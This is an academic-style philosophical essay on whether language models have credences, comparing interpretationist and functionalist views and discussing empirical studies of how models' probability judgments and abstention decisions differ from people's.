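Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a similar claim by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

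Gauge and Broker both do well on this test. An observer can predict everything Gauge does by attributing correct credences to it and supposing that it always values the fruit at £200. She can predict Broker's choices by attributing to it credences of 80% and 20% and the correct values.

But she could predict Gauge's use of the heaters just as well from the rule that it lights them when a certain number exceeds 50%. Attributing a credence helps more when it also predicts other things, such as what Gauge will conclude about the road. Interpretationists differ over how much more it has to predict. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes without being conscious or intelligent. So an interpretationist could accept that a frost alarm has credences without thinking it is either.

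Chatbots behave in far more varied ways, which makes the test harder to pass. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. These states carry information, affect what the models write and support familiar patterns of reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, which they think also require robust dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to best explain them, and find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

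The evidence on credences is similarly mixed. A single hidden number predicts the reports and decisions of the most capable models well, as an interpretationist would hope. However, rewording a question can change a model's probability as much as fairly strong evidence should. An observer who attributed one fixed credence to the model would then make bad predictions, but might do better by attributing a vague credence, or a different one in each conversation.

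Interpretationists and functionalists disagree most clearly about systems that behave as if they had a mental state but have no single internal state that plays its role. Schwitzgebel imagines something made of solid balsa wood that would always act exactly like a person who hates plaid dungarees. It couldn't exist in practice, but an interpretationist has to say that it would hate plaid dungarees. A functionalist would deny this, because nothing inside the wood plays the role of that hatred. A more realistic case is a language model with one circuit for reporting confidence and another for making choices, where the two always happen to agree. The interpretationist can attribute a single credence to the model, while the functionalist will say that no one state plays the credence's role.

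In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to match parts of a network to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that such research should start from behaviour. Functionalists can accept much of that advice, because they also need to study behaviour to learn what an internal state does, even if they think having a credence takes more than behaving as if one had it.

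### States that only resemble credences

Someone could instead hold that a language model's states are of a different kind from credences. Keeling and Street coin "schmedences" for mental states that resemble credences in certain respects but are of a different kind. They introduce the word to clarify that researchers who attribute credences to models mean the same kind of state that people have, and they don't claim that models have schmedences.

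Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for whatever a system has when we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. He leaves open whether the system also has real beliefs, so that people can discuss what a chatbot takes to be true without first settling that question. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he attributes quasi-beliefs to virtual entities tied to particular conversations, rather than to a model as a whole. This fits the evidence that a model's confidence depends heavily on the reasoning in a particular run.

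Schwitzgebel's "belief*" requires the outward dispositions of belief and the thinking that goes with them, but not consciousness. A language model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, uses the fact when it is relevant, rarely contradicts it or claims not to know, and sticks to it unless it receives new evidence. In March 2025 he thought that models had some beliefs* about common knowledge but not about much else. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer about whether waffles were better than eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, its response began with iron and ended with cobalt. He also noted that models were changing fast.

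Gauge and Broker both have quasi-credences, since an observer can make sense of their behavior by attributing degrees of confidence to them. Whether they have credences* depends on how much of the usual pattern someone demands, as with in-between cases. The claim that Gauge has only a schmedence is stronger, and defending it requires arguing that weighing stakes is part of what makes a state a credence, and that Gauge is not just a credence-holder with a defect.

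Schwitzgebel argues against drawing such lines too readily. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan acts, thinks and feels exactly as she does but has a very different kind of brain. If we said that Jordan merely "schmelieves" it, we would need another word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than either of the others, because what they have in common is all you need to know to avoid buying either of them plaid dungarees. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" should refer to what they share.

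His argument works well against someone who denies that models have credences just because they are made of computer chips. It doesn't show that Gauge has credences, because Gauge differs from a normal believer in what it does. If you learn that your friend thinks there is a 31% chance of frost, you can expect her to protect a valuable plant, but you can't expect the same of Gauge.

Still, a broader category might be useful. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers treats an AI system's probabilities as corresponding to credences because the system uses them when acting on its goals. Millière and Buckner say his wider aim is to find "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not share all the features of human belief and desire. Such a category could include both credences and schmedences, and researchers could then study where they differ.

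### Whether any part is essential

If Broker's number were stuck at 80% whatever the evidence, Broker would light the heaters whenever a frost would cost more than £125. A system that ignored frost and lit the heaters whenever the fruit at risk was worth more than £125 would do the same. Nothing in Broker's behaviour would then distinguish confidence in frost from a strong concern for fruit. Some response to evidence therefore seems essential, because it helps make a state a credence instead of a desire.

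The requirement that credences respond to evidence should apply to a kind of state within a system, so individual states can be exceptions. A man with a delusion may be certain that his neighbours are spying on him, whatever the evidence. He plainly has a high credence that they are spying, and his confidence about most other things, such as whether the shop is open, does respond to evidence. Lewis treats the madman similarly, counting his pain as pain because of what such states normally do in other people.

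A credence doesn't have to guide any actual choices, if the Zen monk who wants nothing has credences. But the requirement that it could guide choices if the system acquired values seems harder to give up. Without that requirement, a spreadsheet that applies Bayes' theorem would have credences, unless some other condition ruled it out. A credence probably also has to play some part in inference, since a state that had no effect on other conclusions would be subdoxastic.

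A state could have all of these connections and still perform badly. On this account, Broker has credences because its number responds to evidence and combines with values, however poor its estimates are. Whether Gauge has them depends on whether its probability could combine with other values, which its record with the heaters doesn't show. Someone who judged the two systems only by their accuracy about frost would probably rank Gauge above Broker.

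### Noise, bias and missing parts

Not every mistake shows that part of the role is missing. If someone's credence in frost is 0.3 but her answers vary between 0.2 and 0.4, the average of many answers will be close to 0.3. If her answers are always about 0.2 too high, averaging won't correct them, but they will still rise and fall with the evidence. If she has no credence in frost, there may be no pattern for averaging to recover.

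Noise can even produce errors that look like failures of logic. Imannezhad and colleagues describe a theory on which people have coherent probabilities but report them inaccurately, especially for complicated events. Suppose someone's credence that Linda is a bank teller is 0.30, and her credence that Linda is both a feminist and a bank teller is 0.28. An error of a few percentage points in either answer could make her report the second as more probable than the first.

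Imannezhad and colleagues compared a model's errors with people's using an earlier study in which Americans predicted the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning particular states, alone or in combination. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. The model had access to only its last seven answers.

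| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error where two opposite outcomes should add up to 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error where four combined outcomes should add up to 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" judged more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

When people overrated a combination, they judged it more probable than both of its parts 37% of the time. GPT-5 almost never did so.

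If people have credences despite such errors, incoherence of this sort can't show that GPT-5 lacks them. But its near-perfect score on opposite outcomes is less impressive than it looks, because the six questions about single states came first. When GPT-5 was asked about Trump in Ohio, it could still see that it had given Biden 40% there. Being able to see earlier answers is less likely to explain its results on combined outcomes, since there were 72 of those questions and it could see only seven answers at a time.

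Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's errors are different in kind from people's, not just less noisy. Their main evidence is that GPT-5 runs with more "and" errors also had more "or" errors (a correlation of 0.97), while the two were unrelated in people (0.03). They suggest that a single mechanism causes both in GPT-5, but add that the correlation might arise because the model made so few errors.

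A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 treats opposites consistently. Biden wins Ohio or Michigan unless Trump wins both. Suppose a model gives Trump a 30% chance of winning Michigan and a 35% chance of winning both states, which is an "and" error of 5 points. If it treats opposites consistently, it must give Biden a 70% chance of winning Michigan and a 65% chance of winning at least one of the two states, which is an "or" error of 5 points. For such a model, every "and" error comes with an equal "or" error, which would also explain why GPT-5's two error rates were almost identical. If so, the correlation reflects GPT-5's consistency about opposites and is little evidence of how it judges combinations. Either way, such orderly errors look more like a bias in a working process than like noise or the absence of a process.

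Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found a different bias. They split each of 105 items from COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning, into two, giving 210 pairs of sentences such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished". They asked people how likely the second sentence was given the first, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 25 and 30 people judged each pair. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each pair 30 times.

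The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely. But they seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale, even where people's median rating was there. GPT-5 avoided the middle less than the others did. A system that overstates its confidence in this way may still have credences, as an overconfident person does. The bias would be more worrying if the models could register only "likely" and "unlikely", because credences have to come in degrees.

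Kamath and colleagues also found that people's ratings of a pair almost always varied more than a model's. But the human ratings came from different people, who may have disagreed, while thirty answers from one model are more like thirty answers from one person. The difference therefore doesn't show that people's credences are noisier.

*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* uses a task that separates choosing which evidence to collect from drawing conclusions from it. Longer reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions but only slightly better at collecting evidence. A system that reasons for longer may therefore come closer to an ideal believer in one respect while hardly changing in another.

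Models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, which resembles Gauge's fixed cutoff. This doesn't look like noise, because a model that weighed the stakes erratically would still abstain more often on average at higher penalties.

But models may be capable of this weighing without using it. Millière and Buckner stress that a system can be competent at something and still perform badly because of an unrelated obstacle. Older models that mostly ignored the penalty when they had a question to answer refused an equivalent gamble almost every time. When GPT-5.6 Terra reasoned in writing about patients, it switched its decisions close to the correct thresholds. These results suggest that a tendency to answer, or a lack of room to work out a threshold, often prevents models from using this ability.

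Millière and Buckner also describe a way to find the source of an individual error. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a researcher can check whether its internal activity represents the subject as plural. She can then change that activity to represent a singular subject and see whether the verb becomes correct. If it does, the model had misrepresented the subject, and this caused the error.

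The same method could distinguish Gauge's fault from Broker's in a language model. When a model gives an answer it should have withheld, a researcher could check its internal confidence. If the confidence was too high and lowering it makes the model abstain, the model estimated badly but acted on its estimate, as Broker does. If the confidence was already low enough to justify abstaining, the model estimated well but didn't use the estimate properly when choosing whether to answer, as with Gauge.

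### What depends on the answer

Some of the disagreement is only about words. We can call Gauge's state a credence, an in-between case or a schmedence, but once we know exactly how Gauge updates, what it infers and when it lights the heaters, the label doesn't change what we should expect it to do. Schwitzgebel recommends attributing beliefs* to a model when the attribution is good enough for the purpose. By that standard, the orchard's owner can say that Gauge "thinks frost is unlikely" when deciding whether to salt the road, but she shouldn't rely on that description when deciding whether to leave Gauge in charge of the heaters.

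Goldstein and Levinstein mention the more radical possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. In that case, it might be better to design new concepts than to keep asking whether models fit the old ones.

The choice of word matters more when people use "credence" to predict something they haven't tested. A hospital manager who hears that a model is 90% confident of a diagnosis may assume that the model would be more cautious if a mistake could be fatal. That would be reasonable to assume about a doctor. If models' states reliably lack this link between stakes and caution, a separate word would help her avoid the assumption.

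Whether a model has definite credences also affects what counts as honesty, if an honest model is one whose statements match its own confidence. A model that has a definite credence of 0.9 and reports 0.6 misreports its own state. If the model is an in-between case, with a state that fits 0.6 in conversation and 0.9 in action, there may be no single number it ought to report. Developers would have to make its confidence more consistent before it could report that confidence honestly.

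Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also matter for whether someone can harm an AI system, and for whether it might pursue goals that conflict with ours. Credences alone settle neither issue. The monk has credences but wants nothing, so he has no desires anyone could frustrate and no goals that could conflict with anyone else's.
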